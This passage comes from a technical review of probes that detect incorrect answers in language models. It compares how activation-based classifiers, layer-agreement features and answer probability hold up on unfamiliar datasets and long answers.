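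However, a feature can lose less performance on a new dataset and still do worse there. If the confidence feature separated the classes by only half a standard deviation, it would score 0.64 everywhere, which is below the whole activation's score on the new dataset. A developer should therefore compare the scores on new data and ignore the size of the drop.

Changing what the probe reads doesn't always make it much worse on familiar data. *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) replaced the activation with a small set of scores for how much the layers agree. Its method was on average at most 1.8 points worse there than ordinary probes in area under the precision-recall curve.

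Srey and colleagues also found that more flexible classifiers helped weak features on familiar data but generally made transfer worse. On two multiple-choice datasets, asking the model for a one-sentence explanation rather than the answer alone generally made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, although the model's accuracy did not fall.

In a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in long texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. With compact features, these probes were among the best detectors for Qwen-3-8B on average. For Gemma and Llama models, methods that needed no training were often as good or better, and some combinations of feature and subject performed close to chance. They recommend the trained probes as a starting point for developers who will later collect labels from their own setting.

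*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) measured how probe performance changes as the training data become less like the test data. The metric is how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when the least certain ones are rejected first. A score of 1 means the rejection order is perfect, and 0 means it is random. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over three datasets with short answers, using the same amount of training data throughout.

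| Detector | Same dataset | Mixed tasks, test dataset left out | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, top layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Hybrid of activation density and answer probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
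| Answer probability alone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Answer probability needs no training, so changing the training data can't hurt it. On short answers, only one trained detector beat it on new data, by 0.02. The choice of layer made a difference of 0.09 on familiar data and up to 0.49 on new data, so if a new method also changes the layer, much of its apparent robustness may come from that change.

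The hybrid's score fell to −0.14, even though one of its two components would have scored 0.57 alone. As with Ha and Vo's detector on SWAG, adding a robust feature didn't stop the fragile part from dominating the result.

These numbers depend on how the researchers judged the answers. When Stacey and colleagues used a language model as the judge, the middle-layer classifier kept 66% of its performance after training on one dataset from a different task, rather than the 51% it kept with an automatic score for factual consistency. On long answers, its score fell from 0.33 on familiar data to between 0.08 and 0.14 on new data, even with the language model as judge. With the automatic score, answer probability was no better than chance on long answers, so developers can't rely on it as a fallback.
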